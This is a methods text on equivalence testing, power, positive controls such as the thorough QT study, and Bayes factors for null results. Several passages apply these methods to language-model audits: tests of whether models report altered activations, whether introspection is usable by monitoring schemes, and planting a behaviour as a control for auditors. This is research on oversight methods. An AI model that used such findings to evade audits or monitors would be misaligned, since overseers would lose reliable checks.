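The small-telescopes margin is based on the effect size the original study could detect, not on how large an effect must be to matter. A less sensitive original study therefore gives a wider margin. If the original study had five people per group, the margin is about 1.1 standard deviations, and an effect just below that could be very important.

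### Expert opinion and standard benchmarks

Riesthuis and colleagues asked 41 memory researchers for the smallest effect size of interest in several experiments on false memories. An anchor-based method would not work because people do not know which of their memories are false. In one scenario, participants study ten lists of related words and often "remember" a word that was missing from a list. The researchers had to say how much a therapy would have to change the number of these false memories, out of ten, to matter in practice.

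There was no consensus among the 34 who answered. From the options offered, six chose a difference of one false memory and eight chose a difference of two or more. Others wrote in their own figures, which ranged from 0.01 to 6. Seven chose any statistically significant difference, as did ten of the 33 who answered for theoretical purposes.

The smallest statistically significant difference cannot serve as a SESOI, because it depends on the sample size. It is about 0.28 standard deviations with 100 people per group and 0.03 with 10,000. If the true effect is zero, an equivalence test with this margin would pass only about a quarter of the time, however large the study, because the margin shrinks in proportion to the standard error.

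Experts may do better with more guidance, or with a question closer to a decision they make in practice. *Through the lens of legal professionals* (Riesthuis, Rassin et al., 2025) asked 97 lawyers and judges how many errors they would allow an eyewitness before taking legal action. Most gave a figure between one and three, depending on the type of error, though some would never act on such errors. *Determining the Smallest Effect Size of Interest* (Riesthuis, Otgaar et al., 2026) found that most of the 57 memory researchers it studied could set a SESOI with the materials provided, which shows that the task is feasible but not that the researchers would agree on a value.

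When researchers have no better basis for choosing, many use the benchmarks of the psychologist Jacob Cohen, who called a difference of 0.2 standard deviations small. Cohen described his benchmarks as "arbitrary conventions" for such cases. Later researchers derived new benchmarks from published results. These benchmarks varied greatly between fields and were mostly lower than Cohen's. But even a good estimate of the typical effect in a field does not show which effects matter.

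Dividing by the standard deviation also means that the same improvement can give different effect sizes. An improvement of two points on a depression scale is 0.2 standard deviations if the standard deviation of scores is ten points, and 0.4 if it is five. Benchmarks can also be far from what people notice. In the mood study, the 0.31 points for positive emotions are about 0.4 standard deviations of the ratings, twice Cohen's small effect.

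Campbell and Gustafson nevertheless see a use for 0.2 when the units of a scale mean little to anyone. They suggest that journals adopt default margins, which researchers could not adjust to suit their results. However, passing a test against such a margin would show only that an effect is small by Cohen's convention, and researchers would still need to argue that it is too small to matter.

### Margins chosen after seeing the data

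If a researcher calculates the 90% confidence interval first and then sets the margin just outside it, the equivalence test passes every time, whatever the true effect, so passing it is no evidence that the effect is negligible. For example, if the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.5, the researcher would set the margin at 0.51. Campbell and Gustafson call this the pathological case. In their simulations, the rate of false claims rises as the margin depends more closely on the data.

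They conclude that a valid margin has to be independent of the data but need not be set beforehand. A trial of Afrezza, an inhaled insulin, aimed to show that the drug was better than another diabetes treatment and failed. The company had set no margin for showing that it was no worse. The FDA's statistician applied the agency's usual margin for insulins, 0.4 percentage points on a measure of long-term blood sugar called HbA1c. The 95% interval reached only 0.3, so the FDA could accept the claim that Afrezza was no worse. The statistician applied the margin after the trial, but the results had not influenced it.

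A European regulatory committee has allowed companies to narrow a margin after seeing the results, but not to widen it. If a generic drug's interval runs from 0.90 to 1.15, the company may claim those limits instead of 0.80 to 1.25, but if it runs from 0.75 to 1.20, the company may not widen the limits to fit. Campbell and Gustafson point out that this gives companies an incentive to start with the widest possible margin and narrow it later.

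Narrowing the margin after seeing the data does not increase the rate of false claims, but it makes the result hard to repeat. Tie-Hua Ng showed that if researchers always claim the narrowest margin that passes, a second trial of the same size has about a 50% chance of passing with that margin, because two identical trials are equally likely to produce the tighter confidence limit. Campbell and Gustafson therefore recommend that someone with no stake in the result, such as a regulator or a journal's reviewers, set the margin.

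### Reporting the tightest margin

A researcher who cannot defend a margin can report the smallest one at which the data would pass the equivalence test. This limit is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval. In the running example, it is 0.28 with 100 people per group and 0.58 with 20. The arithmetic is the same as in the pathological case, but the claim is only that any effect is smaller than the reported limit, which is false in at most 5% of studies if the assumptions hold. Adding "and therefore negligible" would be an error, because the limit reflects the study's precision rather than a judgement about importance.

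*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) used this approach to study whether language models can report on their own computation. Ferrara altered a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it processes text) and asked the model whether anything had changed. In "sham" runs, Ferrara asked the same question without altering anything. The outcome was the probability that the model's answer pointed more strongly to a change in an altered run than in a sham run, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%.

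The most precise estimate, from 11,216 pairs of runs on two of the eight models, was 50.07%. The 95% interval for a related measure excluded zero, so an ordinary test would have been significant. Inverting the equivalence test showed that any advantage over guessing was below 0.11 percentage points at the 5% level. The equivalence test would have failed with a margin of 0.10 percentage points (p = 0.081).

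This removes the choice of a threshold, as Ferrara intended, but someone must still decide whether 0.11 points is small enough to ignore. Ferrara argues that it is, because an advantage of about one extra correct answer in a thousand is too small for any monitoring scheme to use. That is still a judgement about the SESOI made after seeing the result, but it is easy to accept because any plausible margin would be much wider.

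A tight bound can give a false sense of certainty because it covers only sampling error. Ferrara left out pairs in which an answer was unreadable. Counting those answers as reporting no change moved the related measure from 0.004 to −0.122, a shift far larger than the sampling error. The shift arose because altered runs produced more unreadable answers, so it is not evidence that the models detected anything.

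The bound also applies only to the models' yes-or-no reports. In a smaller set of 190 runs, one model always answered that nothing had changed, but its stated confidence distinguished altered from sham runs with a score of 64.7%. A reader who assumed the bound covered everything the model reported would have missed this effect of nearly 15 points.

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, are more cautious in naming such results. They studied how the scores given to research proposals change when a newer version of a large language model (LLM) replaces an older one as the judge. On average, the new version scored proposals about 0.3 standard deviations higher than the old one in one model family and about 0.3 lower in another. Giving both versions the same facts about each proposal narrowed the gap by an estimated 0.06, and the data ruled out an effect of 0.143 or more.

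Zhang and Yang call this figure an "exclusion bound" rather than a demonstration of equivalence because they derived it from the data instead of from a SESOI. In a test on another family with only 33 proposals, the bound was 0.427, which they treat as inconclusive because an effect just below it could easily matter. They also warn that effects too small to exclude could accumulate when an automated system uses the judge many times.

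An effect as large as the bound of 0.143 would close nearly half of the gap to be explained, which was about 0.3, so the bound is not obviously small. The data rule out a difference in available facts as the explanation for the whole gap, but they do not show that the facts made a negligible difference.

### Measures without an agreed scale

Margins are especially hard to set for measurements taken inside a language model. An auditor might measure how much training changed an activation, how accurately a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) detects a concept, or the effect of ablating (switching off) a component. Researchers have not agreed how large any of these results must be to matter.

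The size of a change inside a model poorly predicts its effects. Ferrara explains that a change in a random direction usually does less damage than a targeted change of the same size. To compare the two fairly, Ferrara adjusted the random changes until they disturbed the model's next-word predictions about as much as the targeted ones did. In one model the match was within about 1%, but in another the random changes disturbed the predictions about 40% more.

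Probe accuracy raises a similar problem. When Ferrara shuffled the labels so that there was nothing to learn, 5% of probes still scored 12.5 percentage points or more above chance on 48 test cases. An accuracy of 60% on a test of that size could therefore be noise. The shuffled-label result indicates how large an effect must be for an auditor to detect it, but a detectable effect may still be too small to matter.

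A SESOI is easier to set for behaviour than for internal measures, because people can say how many harmful answers or failed tasks they would tolerate. Behaviour could also anchor the SESOI for internal measures, as people's reports of feeling different do for mood ratings. An auditor would alter an activation by increasing amounts, record the behaviour at each step, and use the internal change at which behaviour shifts by its SESOI as the margin for the internal measure.

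The conversion would hold only for the prompts and the kind of alteration tested. It could also fail for ablation, because other parts of a model sometimes compensate for a component that has been switched off. The component may then matter even though removing it barely changes the output.

The better place for the margin depends on the claim. A margin on behaviour suits the claim that a model will rarely misbehave, but if the claim is that the model contains no trace of some goal or event, such a margin can miss a trace that exists. In the two models that Ferrara tested most closely, the yes-or-no reports were practically at chance, while probes detected the alteration from the activations with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy.

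## Power analysis and positive controls

A study can miss a real effect because it has too few observations to distinguish the effect from sampling error, or because its measurements do not respond to the effect. Power analysis deals with the first problem, and positive controls, which are cases where the effect is known to be present, deal with the second. The yes-or-no reports in Ferrara's study had the second problem. More runs would not have made them informative, because the answers hardly depended on whether anything had been altered.

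### How large a study has to be

In the running example, a difference is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference is δ standard deviations, the probability of a significant result is about

power = Φ(δ/SE − 1.96), where SE = √(2/*n*)

and Φ is again the standard normal probability. With 100 people per group, a true difference of 0.3 is 2.12 standard errors, so the power is Φ(0.16), or 56%.

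Researchers can also fix the power and solve for the effect. The result is the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that the design would detect with that power. For 80% power it is

minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × SE,

because Φ(0.84) is 80%. This gives 0.40 with 100 people per group and 0.89 with 20. Solving for the sample size instead gives *n* = 2 × (2.8/δ)² per group, or about 175 people for a difference of 0.3 and about 390 for a difference of 0.2.

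When the outcome has units, the researcher also needs its standard deviation, which has to come from earlier work. In *Guidelines for effective sample size determination*, Lenth (2001) plans a trial with 80% power to detect a 15 mm Hg drop in blood pressure from a treatment. Past experiments with similar subjects and instruments suggest a standard deviation of 20 mm Hg. He tests only for a reduction, so 1.65 replaces 1.96 in the formula, which gives about 22 people per group. If the standard deviation were 30 mm Hg, the trial would have only about 50% power.

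An equivalence test needs its own calculation, since the sought result is now a pass. If the true difference is zero and the margin is *m*, then

power = 2Φ(*m*/SE − 1.65) − 1 (or zero, if this is negative),

and 80% power requires *n* = 2 × ((1.65 + 1.28)/*m*)² people per group. The 1.28 takes the place of 0.84 because the estimate can now miss on either side, which leaves 10% for each. For a margin of 0.3, the researcher needs about 190 people per group, almost twice as many as in the running example.

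These figures assume a true difference of exactly zero, which is the most favourable case. The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calculates that 90% power with a margin of 0.5 takes 88 people per group if the true difference is zero, but 109 if it is 0.1. With a narrower margin of 0.3 and 80% power, a true difference of 0.1 raises the requirement from about 190 per group to about 310. A researcher who expects a small but real effect should allow for it when choosing the sample size, or the study will probably be inconclusive.

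The formulas also assume a fixed sample size without repeated testing as data accumulate. In *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees*, Patra and Jha (2026) simulated studies with no true effect and tested each one up to 100 times as the data came in. At least one test reached significance in 37.6% of the studies.

### Power calculated from the result

Many researchers calculate power only after a non-significant result, to judge whether they can trust it. A common version, "observed power", treats the observed effect as the true effect. Statistical packages such as SPSS can report it. Hoenig and Heisey (2001), in *The Abuse of Power*, list 19 applied journals that had published articles in favour of calculating power after the experiment. Two of these journals asked authors for such calculations.

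Observed power adds no information to the p-value, because both depend only on how many standard errors separate the estimate from zero. In the running example, observed power is 6% with 100 people per group and 5% with 20, even though the larger design would detect a true difference of 0.5 in 94% of studies and the smaller design in only about a third. When p is exactly 0.05, observed power is about 50%. For a test like this one, a non-significant result therefore always has observed power below about 50%, so researchers can never report finding no significant effect despite high observed power.

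Hoenig and Heisey also point out a paradox. Suppose the researcher with 100 people per group had observed a difference of 0.25 instead of 0.05. The result would still be non-significant, with a p-value of 0.08, but observed power would rise from 6% to 42%. Advocates of observed power treat a null result as more convincing when observed power is higher, so they would have to say that a difference of 0.25 is better evidence of no effect than a difference of 0.05.

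Other researchers calculate the minimum detectable effect after the study and treat it as an upper limit on the true effect. Hoenig and Heisey extend their paradox to this practice. If two studies with the same sample size observe the same difference, the less noisy one has the smaller detectable effect, so it appears to support the null hypothesis better, yet it also has the lower p-value. This extension is less convincing because a high p-value is a poor measure of support for the null hypothesis, and the less noisy study rules out a wider range of effects.

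A better objection is that the minimum detectable effect does not depend on the observed difference. With 100 people per group, it is always 0.40. If the observed difference is 0.05, the upper limit of the 90% interval is 0.28, so 0.40 is too cautious as an upper bound. If the observed difference is 0.25, the upper limit is 0.48, so a true difference of 0.45 is compatible with the data even though the design had 89% power to detect it.

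Researchers also ignore the estimate when they accept "no meaningful effect" because the result is non-significant and the design had enough power, and this leads to odd decisions. The table compares this rule, requiring 80% power to detect a difference of 0.3, to an equivalence test with a margin of 0.3.

| People per group | Largest difference accepted under the power rule | Largest difference accepted under TOST |
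|---|---|---|
| 100 | none (power too low) | 0.07 |
| 175 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

With 175 people per group, an observed difference of 0.2 counts as small under the power rule, although the 90% interval reaches 0.38. With 10,000 per group, an observed difference of 0.05 does not count as small, although the interval ends at 0.07. The rule makes it harder to show that an effect is small as the estimate becomes more precise, when it should become easier.

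A power calculation made after a study can still be informative. Altman and Bland's calculation for the octreotide trial was informative because it used the difference that the investigators had said they cared about. Replication Index's *The Use of “Post-Hoc Power” Calculations* (2026) criticizes methodologists for treating power analysis as always desirable before a study but suspect afterwards. Where the assumed effect size comes from matters more than when the calculation is done. A plan that takes its effect size from a small pilot study has much the same weakness as observed power.

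### Which bounds a null result has tested well

Jerzy Neyman, who helped develop the theory of power, thought power could help interpret null results. As Mayo and Spanos (2006) recount, he wrote in 1957 that a non-significant result justifies a decision for the null hypothesis only if the test had a probability of about 95% or more of detecting an appreciable error in that hypothesis. With 100 people per group, power reaches 95% for a difference of 0.51 standard deviations, so by Neyman's standard any non-significant result would rule out differences of that size.

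Mayo and Spanos consider this too coarse, because it treats an observed difference of 0.05 and one of 0.25 alike. They replace power with severity. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and would very probably have agreed less well if it were false. For the claim that the true difference is at most δ, when the study observed *d*, severity is the probability of observing a difference larger than *d* if the true difference were δ:

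severity = Φ((δ − *d*)/SE).

The table applies this to the design with 100 people per group.

| Claim about the true difference | Power to detect a difference of this size | Severity if the study observed 0.05 | Severity if it observed 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.1 | 11% | 64% | 14% |
| At most 0.2 | 29% | 86% | 36% |
| At most 0.3 | 56% | 96% | 64% |
| At most 0.4 | 81% | 99% | 86% |
| At most 0.5 | 94% | 99.9% | 96% |

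The running example tested the bound of 0.1 poorly but the bound of 0.3 well, even though the design had only 56% power for a difference of 0.3, because the estimate was close to zero. Mayo and Spanos want researchers to report the poorly tested claims too. In their example, "Ms Rosy" tests whether a mean exceeds 12, observes 12.3 with a standard error of 0.2, and concludes from the non-significant result that any excess is at most 0.1. Her claim has a severity of 16%, compared with 99.97% for the claim that the excess is at most 1.

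The severity of a claim is 1 minus the p-value for its opposite, as *Possibility-theoretic statistical inference offers performance and probativeness assurances* (2023) explains. The bound of 0.3 has a severity of 96% because the upper half of the equivalence test gave a p-value of 0.04. The bound with exactly 95% severity is 0.28, the upper end of the 90% interval.

Supporters of severity reply that a confidence interval treats all the values inside it alike. The psychologist Brian Haig makes this argument in *Many perspectives on Deborah Mayo's "Statistical Inference as Severe Testing"* (Gelman, Haig et al., 2019), and *Statistical Significance Revisited* (2026) also describes severity as an improvement on intervals. The complaint is fair when a researcher reports a single interval, but reporting confidence limits at several levels gives readers the same numbers as a severity assessment,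 so the advantage of severity is mostly in interpretation.

Glymour objects in *Power, Severity, and Asymptotic Behavior* that severity does not improve as the sample grows. If the true difference is exactly 0.3, the severity of the claim that it is below 0.3 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 100%, however large the study. A reader who accepts claims with at least 95% severity will accept this false claim 5% of the time. The error would disappear only if larger studies used a stricter threshold.

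The calculation is correct, but it concerns a true value exactly at the bound, where an equivalence test at the 5% level has the same error rate. Away from the bound, severity improves with larger samples. If the true difference is zero, the typical severity of the 0.3 bound rises from 98% with 100 people per group to more than 99.99% with 400.

A more serious limitation is that the formula assumes a true difference of δ would show up in full in the data. Mayo, quoted by Haig, informally defines a severe test as one that "probably would have found flaws, were they present". A test with an unresponsive instrument doesn't meet that definition, even if its calculated severity is high.

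### When the measurements do not respond

Suppose the outcome measure in the running example registers only a fifth of any effect, so a true difference of 0.5 appears as 0.1. With a margin of 0.3, the researcher will wrongly claim equivalence 29% of the time with 100 people per group, 88% of the time with 400 and 99.8% of the time with 1,000. The error rate rises because a larger sample narrows the interval around 0.1 instead of 0.5. With a measure that registered the full effect, the rate would be about 0.1% with 100 people per group and lower in larger studies.

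If the measure captures a fraction *r* of the effect, the bound on the true difference is the bound on the observed difference divided by *r*. In the running example, the upper limit of 0.28 becomes 1.4 when *r* is 0.2, and if *r* is zero, the study sets no bound. A larger sample can lower the limit on the observed difference but gives no information about *r*.

FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001) defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. American, European and Japanese regulators agreed on this guidance through the International Conference on Harmonisation (ICH). An effective drug will appear ineffective in a placebo-controlled trial that lacks assay sensitivity. If such a trial instead compares a new drug with an established one, an ineffective new drug can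 appear as good as the established drug, because the two also look alike when neither works in the trial.

Many faults in running a trial can have this effect. Patients may not take their pills, may not have the disease, or may take other medicines that leave little room for improvement. Some may recover anyway. Doctors who know that every patient is receiving a potentially active drug may tend to record blood pressure as normal.

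These faults shrink the difference between groups, while others, such as careless measurement, mainly add noise. Noise makes an equivalence test harder to pass, but faults that shrink the difference can make it easier. Investigators who hope to show a difference therefore have a strong incentive to avoid both kinds of fault, while those who hope to show equivalence have much less reason to make sure that patients take their pills.

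The FDA accepts two kinds of evidence together in place of a direct demonstration. Similar past trials must have reliably distinguished the established drug from a placebo, and the new trial must have followed their design and been well run. The margin cannot exceed the smallest effect that the past trials show the established drug reliably has. With a wider margin, a new drug that has no effect could still be judged "no worse" than the established one.

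Past trials are a weak guide to whether a new trial can detect a working drug in conditions such as depression, anxiety and seasonal allergies, where effective drugs often fail to beat a placebo even in well-run trials. A trial with three groups is more informative because it compares the new drug, an established drug and a placebo under the same circumstances. If the established drug beats the placebo and the new one does not, the trial was able to detect a working drug, so the new drug's failure is some evidence that it doesn't work. If neither drug beats the placebo, the trial provides little evidence about the new drug.

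The same reasoning applies to claims that a drug is free of a side effect. Similar rates of the side effect with drug and placebo support this claim only if the study would have revealed a difference if one existed. The FDA therefore says that such a study should ordinarily include a treatment that does cause the side effect.

### The thorough QT study

Regulators have worked out this requirement in most detail for a side effect of some drugs, a longer QT interval. The QT interval is the time on an electrocardiogram (ECG) from the start of the electrical signal that makes the heart's main chambers contract to the end of their electrical recovery. Lengthening it can lead to a dangerous heart rhythm called torsade de pointes and sometimes to sudden death, and several drugs have left the market for this reason. The interval varies with heart rate, so researchers analyse a corrected value, QTc.

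ICH's *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005) asks manufacturers of most new drugs to run a "thorough QT study", usually in healthy volunteers. Drugs that lengthen the average interval by about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause torsade. The study proceeds in four steps:

1. Volunteers receive the new drug, a placebo and a positive control, either in turn or in separate groups. If it is safe, they receive the new drug at well above the normal dose.
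2. Researchers record ECGs at several times after each dose, and skilled readers measure the intervals.
3. At each time, the researchers calculate the average difference in QTc between drug and placebo. The study is negative if the upper limit of the one-sided 95% confidence interval for the largest difference is below 10 milliseconds.
4. They check that the same study detected the positive control's effect, which should be about 5 milliseconds.

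Step 3 is one half of an equivalence test, with a margin of 10 milliseconds in the direction that matters. The upper limit is the same as the upper end of a 90% interval. Step 4 guards against a study that would have found no effect even if the drug had one.

The control is usually moxifloxacin, an antibiotic. In *The effects of apremilast on the QTc interval in healthy male volunteers*, moxifloxacin lengthened QTc by an average of 6.0 to 9.3 milliseconds between one and four hours after the dose. From two hours onwards, the lower limits of its 98% confidence intervals were above 5 milliseconds, so the study could detect an effect of the relevant size. The upper limits for apremilast, an anti-inflammatory drug, never exceeded 3.1 milliseconds, which ruled out an effect of even half the margin.

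*A Single Supratherapeutic Dose of Atogepant Does Not Affect Cardiac Repolarization* reports a similar result for a migraine drug. Two hours after the dose, moxifloxacin lengthened QTc by 9.6 milliseconds in 59 people, with a 90% interval from 7.7 to 11.4. The upper limits for atogepant were below 10 milliseconds at every time point.

A negative study supports a bound of 10 milliseconds much better than a bound of 5. The ICH chose 10 to give "reasonable assurance" that the average effect is no greater than about 5. But the interval for moxifloxacin in the atogepant study implies a standard error of about 1.1 milliseconds. With that precision, a drug that truly lengthened QTc by 7 milliseconds would have about an 85% chance of passing at any one measurement time. Its chance of passing the whole study would be somewhat lower, because it would have to pass at every measurement time.

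### What a positive control must share with the effect

A study can detect a positive control and still miss the effect it was designed to find, if the control's effect is much larger. In *No Evidence of QTc Interval Prolongation With Baxdrostat Treatment*, moxifloxacin lengthened QTc by an estimated 13.0 milliseconds in 27 people, with a 90% interval from 8.8 to 17.2. That interval implies a standard error of about 2.6 milliseconds. A study with this precision would almost always detect an effect of 13 milliseconds, but would detect an effect of 5 milliseconds only about 62% of the time. A study as precise as the atogepant study would detect the 5-millisecond effect more than 99% of the time.

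This does not undermine the result for baxdrostat, which rests on that drug's own confidence interval. But detecting a strong control shows only that the instrument responds, not that the study is precise enough to detect a weak effect. *ICH guideline E14/S7B* (2022), a set of questions and answers published by the European Medicines Agency, therefore says that too large an effect from the control may cast doubt on the study's ability to detect an effect of 5 milliseconds. In that case, researchers can check whether they also detected the control's effect at times when it was weaker.

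Researchers also need to know the control's usual effect. If moxifloxacin normally adds about 10 milliseconds and a study finds 4, the result may be statistically significant, but the study may be registering less than half of any effect. The EMA asks that the control's effect resemble its usual effect in size and timing. Comparing the observed size with the usual size gives a rough estimate of *r*, the share of an effect that the measurements register.

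Researchers must also use the same procedures for the control and the drug. The EMA requires this for giving the treatments, taking blood and recording ECGs. Volunteers may know when they are receiving the control, but the people who read the ECGs must not. A reader who expected a longer interval might find one by taking extra care or by letting that expectation bias the measurement, and finding it would not show how well they had examined the other recordings.

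Finally, the control should affect the measurement by the same route as the suspected effect. When a new drug belongs to a class known to lengthen QT, the ICH suggests considering a control from that class. Even moxifloxacin is an imperfect control. According to *Moxifloxacin Increases Heart Rate in Humans*, it also speeds up the heart, and the usual correction for heart rate does not fully account for this. Its effect on QTc is therefore harder to demonstrate, and a study could miss that effect for a reason that does not apply to the new drug.

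The similarity of route matters most when researchers use one kind of test to stand in for another. Before human studies, manufacturers test drugs on animals and on hERG, a heart-cell channel whose blockage can lengthen QT. *Modelling of clinical TQT studies outcomes from preclinical cardiovascular safety pharmacology studies* describes a database of 150 drugs, 43 of which lengthened QT in human studies. Preclinical tests had missed 28 of the 43, a detection rate of only 35%. Repeating the tests on more cells or animals might not have helped, because sampling error may not have caused the misses. Even when a control works well in an animal test, the test may still miss some drugs that affect people.

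Regulators sometimes accept a study without a separate positive control. The EMA allows this if researchers have measured QTc at a sufficient multiple, commonly twice, of the highest concentration expected in patients. Any effect that occurs at normal doses should be larger at that concentration and easier to detect. A higher concentration can't compensate for an instrument that does not respond at all, so the EMA also requires recordings of the same quality as in a dedicated study.

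When higher doses are impossible and the laboratory evidence is not reassuring, the EMA is reluctant to conclude without a positive control that there is no effect. If the upper limit is below 10 milliseconds, it accepts only that the true average effect is unlikely to be as large as 20 milliseconds. The earlier calculation gives the same bound if we assume that the study measured only half of the effect.

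Finding a suitable positive control is harder when there is no standard example of the effect, as in brain-stimulation experiments that find no change in behaviour. Auditors of language models can create a control by planting a behaviour in a model, but detecting it validates their method only to the extent that it resembles the behaviour they are worried about.

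## Bayes factors for the null hypothesis

Equivalence tests can support the claim that an effect is small, but not that it is exactly zero. A Bayes factor can favour an exact zero over a stated alternative, because it measures how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. The result depends on how large the researcher assumes the effect would be if it existed, and most disputes about the method concern that assumption. Both methods require an outcome measure that responds to the effect.

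### From prior odds to posterior odds

Pawel and colleagues describe the Bayes factor as the number that turns the odds before the data into the odds after them:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The odds are the probability of the null hypothesis divided by the probability of the alternative. If a researcher considers the two equally probable and the Bayes factor is 6 in favour of the null, the posterior odds are 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. A colleague who accepts the same Bayes factor but thought beforehand that an effect was nine times more probable than no effect ends up with odds of 6 to 9, which is a probability of 40%.

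According to Wong (2022), Bayes factors appeal partly because many researchers want to know how probable a hypothesis is given the data, which a p-value does not measure. To get that probability from a Bayes factor, researchers must also supply the prior odds. They often grade the factor itself instead. On a scale that goes back to Harold Jeffreys, a factor below 3 is weak evidence, 3 to 10 is "substantial", 10 to 100 is "strong" and anything higher is "decisive".

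Coin tosses show how data can support an exact null hypothesis. If a coin is fair, the probability of 50 heads in 100 tosses is 8.0%. Suppose the alternative hypothesis is that the coin's bias is unknown, with every bias equally probable. Every count from 0 to 100 heads then has the same probability, 1 in 101, or about 1.0%. Fifty heads are therefore eight times as probable if the coin is fair, because the null hypothesis concentrates probability near 50 while the alternative spreads it evenly over all the counts. Sixty heads are about equally probable under both hypotheses, and 65 heads are 11 times as probable under the alternative.

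### The default test in the running example

For a difference between two groups, the researcher has to decide how probable each effect size would be if the effect were not zero. Jeffrey Rouder and colleagues proposed a default in 2009, based on earlier work by Jeffreys. It is a Cauchy distribution centred on zero, which looks like a bell curve with much heavier tails. Its density at an effect of δ standard deviations is

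1 / {π*r*(1 + δ²/*r*²)},

where *r* sets the width. Half of the probability lies between −*r* and *r*. Software now usually sets *r* to 0.707, so the default alternative gives a 50% probability to differences larger than 0.707 in either direction and only 18% to differences smaller than 0.2.

The Savage–Dickey ratio provides a simple way to calculate the factor. The researcher assumes the alternative, updates its prior with the data, and compares the height of the curve at zero before and after. If the data have made zero more plausible than it was under the alternative, they favour the null hypothesis by the same ratio. Smithson (2019), in *Can Bayes Factors "Prove" the Null Hypothesis?*, explains this equality in terms of "evidence ratios". With an observed difference of 0.05 and 100 people per group, the calculation is:

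1. The prior density at zero is 1/(π × 0.707) = 0.45.
2. After the update, most of the probability lies close to 0.05, and the density at zero is 2.76.
3. The Bayes factor is 2.76/0.45, or about 6.1 in favour of the null.

With 20 people per group, the updated curve is lower and wider. Its density at zero is 1.44, so the Bayes factor is about 3.2. On the usual scale, both studies provide substantial evidence for the null hypothesis, although the smaller study's 90% confidence interval reaches 0.58.

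This is because the Bayes factor averages over all effect sizes in the alternative, while the table compares zero with one effect size at a time.

| Alternative: the true difference is exactly | Support for zero, 100 per group | Support for zero, 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 0.3 | 4.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 148 | 2.7 |
| 1.0 | 6 billion | 90 |

The smaller study provides almost no evidence about differences up to 0.3, weak evidence against a difference of 0.5, and good evidence against a difference of 1. The default alternative gives 39% of its probability to differences larger than 1, so the Bayes factor of 3.2 comes mostly from evidence against these very large effects. It would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether a medium-sized effect was still possible.

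Changing the width of the prior changes the result almost in proportion.

| Width of the prior (*r*) | Bayes factor for the null, 100 per group | Bayes factor for the null, 20 per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.354 | 3.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.707 | 6.1 | 3.2 |
| 1.414 | 11.9 | 5.8 |

Doubling the prior's scale, *r*, halves its density at zero. The posterior hardly changes, because the data mostly determine its shape, so the ratio of posterior to prior density at zero roughly doubles. A researcher who tries to be neutral by making the prior extremely wide can therefore get any amount of support for the null from the same 200 people.

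### The Jeffreys–Lindley paradox

In a large study, the updated curve is close to a normal distribution around the estimate. Its height at zero is then exp(−*z*²/2)/(SE√(2π)), where *z* is the number of standard errors between the estimate and zero. Dividing by the prior density, 1/(π*r*), and replacing SE with √(2/*n*) gives

Bayes factor for the null ≈ (*r*/2) × √(π*n*) × exp(−*z*²/2).

The p-value depends only on *z*, but the Bayes factor also depends on *n*. Suppose studies of different sizes all find *z* = 1.96, which is just significant at the 5% level. With 100 people per group, the default Bayes factor is 1.1 and favours neither hypothesis. With 1,000 per group it favours the null by a factor of 3, with 10,000 by 9, and with a million by 92. Researchers can therefore reject the null with a significance test and find strong support for it with a Bayes factor, using the same data.

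Smithson reproduces an example of this conflict that Dennis Lindley published in 1957. With 16,818 observations and a test statistic of 1.96, the Bayes factor is 19 to 1 in favour of the null. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, the null has a probability of 95% after the data, although the test rejects it at the 5% level.

With 10,000 people per group and *z* = 1.96, the observed difference is 0.028. A true difference of that size would fit the data about seven times better than zero does, which is why the test rejects zero. The Bayes factor instead compares zero with the default alternative, which gives very little probability to differences that small. Most of the effects the alternative allows would have produced a much larger estimate, so on average it predicts the data worse than zero does.

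A bounded absence claim avoids the conflict. The 90% interval in this example runs from 0.004 to 0.051, so an equivalence test would pass with any margin above 0.051. People who trust the significance test and people who trust the Bayes factor disagree only about whether the effect is exactly zero. Both can accept that it is tiny, which is what matters in most applications.

### Why support for a true null grows slowly

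The same formula shows that evidence accumulates more slowly for a true null hypothesis than against a false one. If the null hypothesis is true, *z* varies from study to study but does not tend to grow with the sample, so the factor grows only with √*n*. If there is a real effect, *z* grows with √*n*, so the term exp(−*z*²/2) shrinks exponentially as *n* increases. The table shows the default factor for two possible estimates.

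| People per group | Factor for the null if the estimate is 0 | Factor for an effect if the estimate is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6.5 | 56 |
| 200 | 9.0 | 20,000 |
| 400 | 12.7 | 3.8 billion |

Even when the estimated effect is exactly zero, the best possible result for the null, it takes about 250 people per group to reach a Bayes factor of 10 in favor of the null and about 25,000 to reach 100. More data rule out ever smaller effects, but the alternative also includes effects very close to zero, which always predict the data about as well as zero does.

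Johnson and Rossell (2010), in *On the use of non-local prior densities in Bayesian hypothesis tests*, regard this imbalance as a defect, noting that such tests often cannot provide strong evidence for a true null hypothesis even with moderately large samples. *Bayesian sample size determination for multi-site replication studies* (2023) finds the same imbalance in simulated replications and says too few papers take it into account.

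As a remedy, Johnson and Rossell propose a "non-local" prior, whose density falls to zero at the null value. It gives effects very close to zero almost no weight under the alternative, so they contribute little to support for the alternative when the null is true. *On Bayes factor functions* (Datta, Guha and colleagues, 2025) shows that with one such prior, the inverse-moment prior, support for a true null grows exponentially with √*n*. That is much faster than √*n* itself, though still slower than the growth of support for a real effect.

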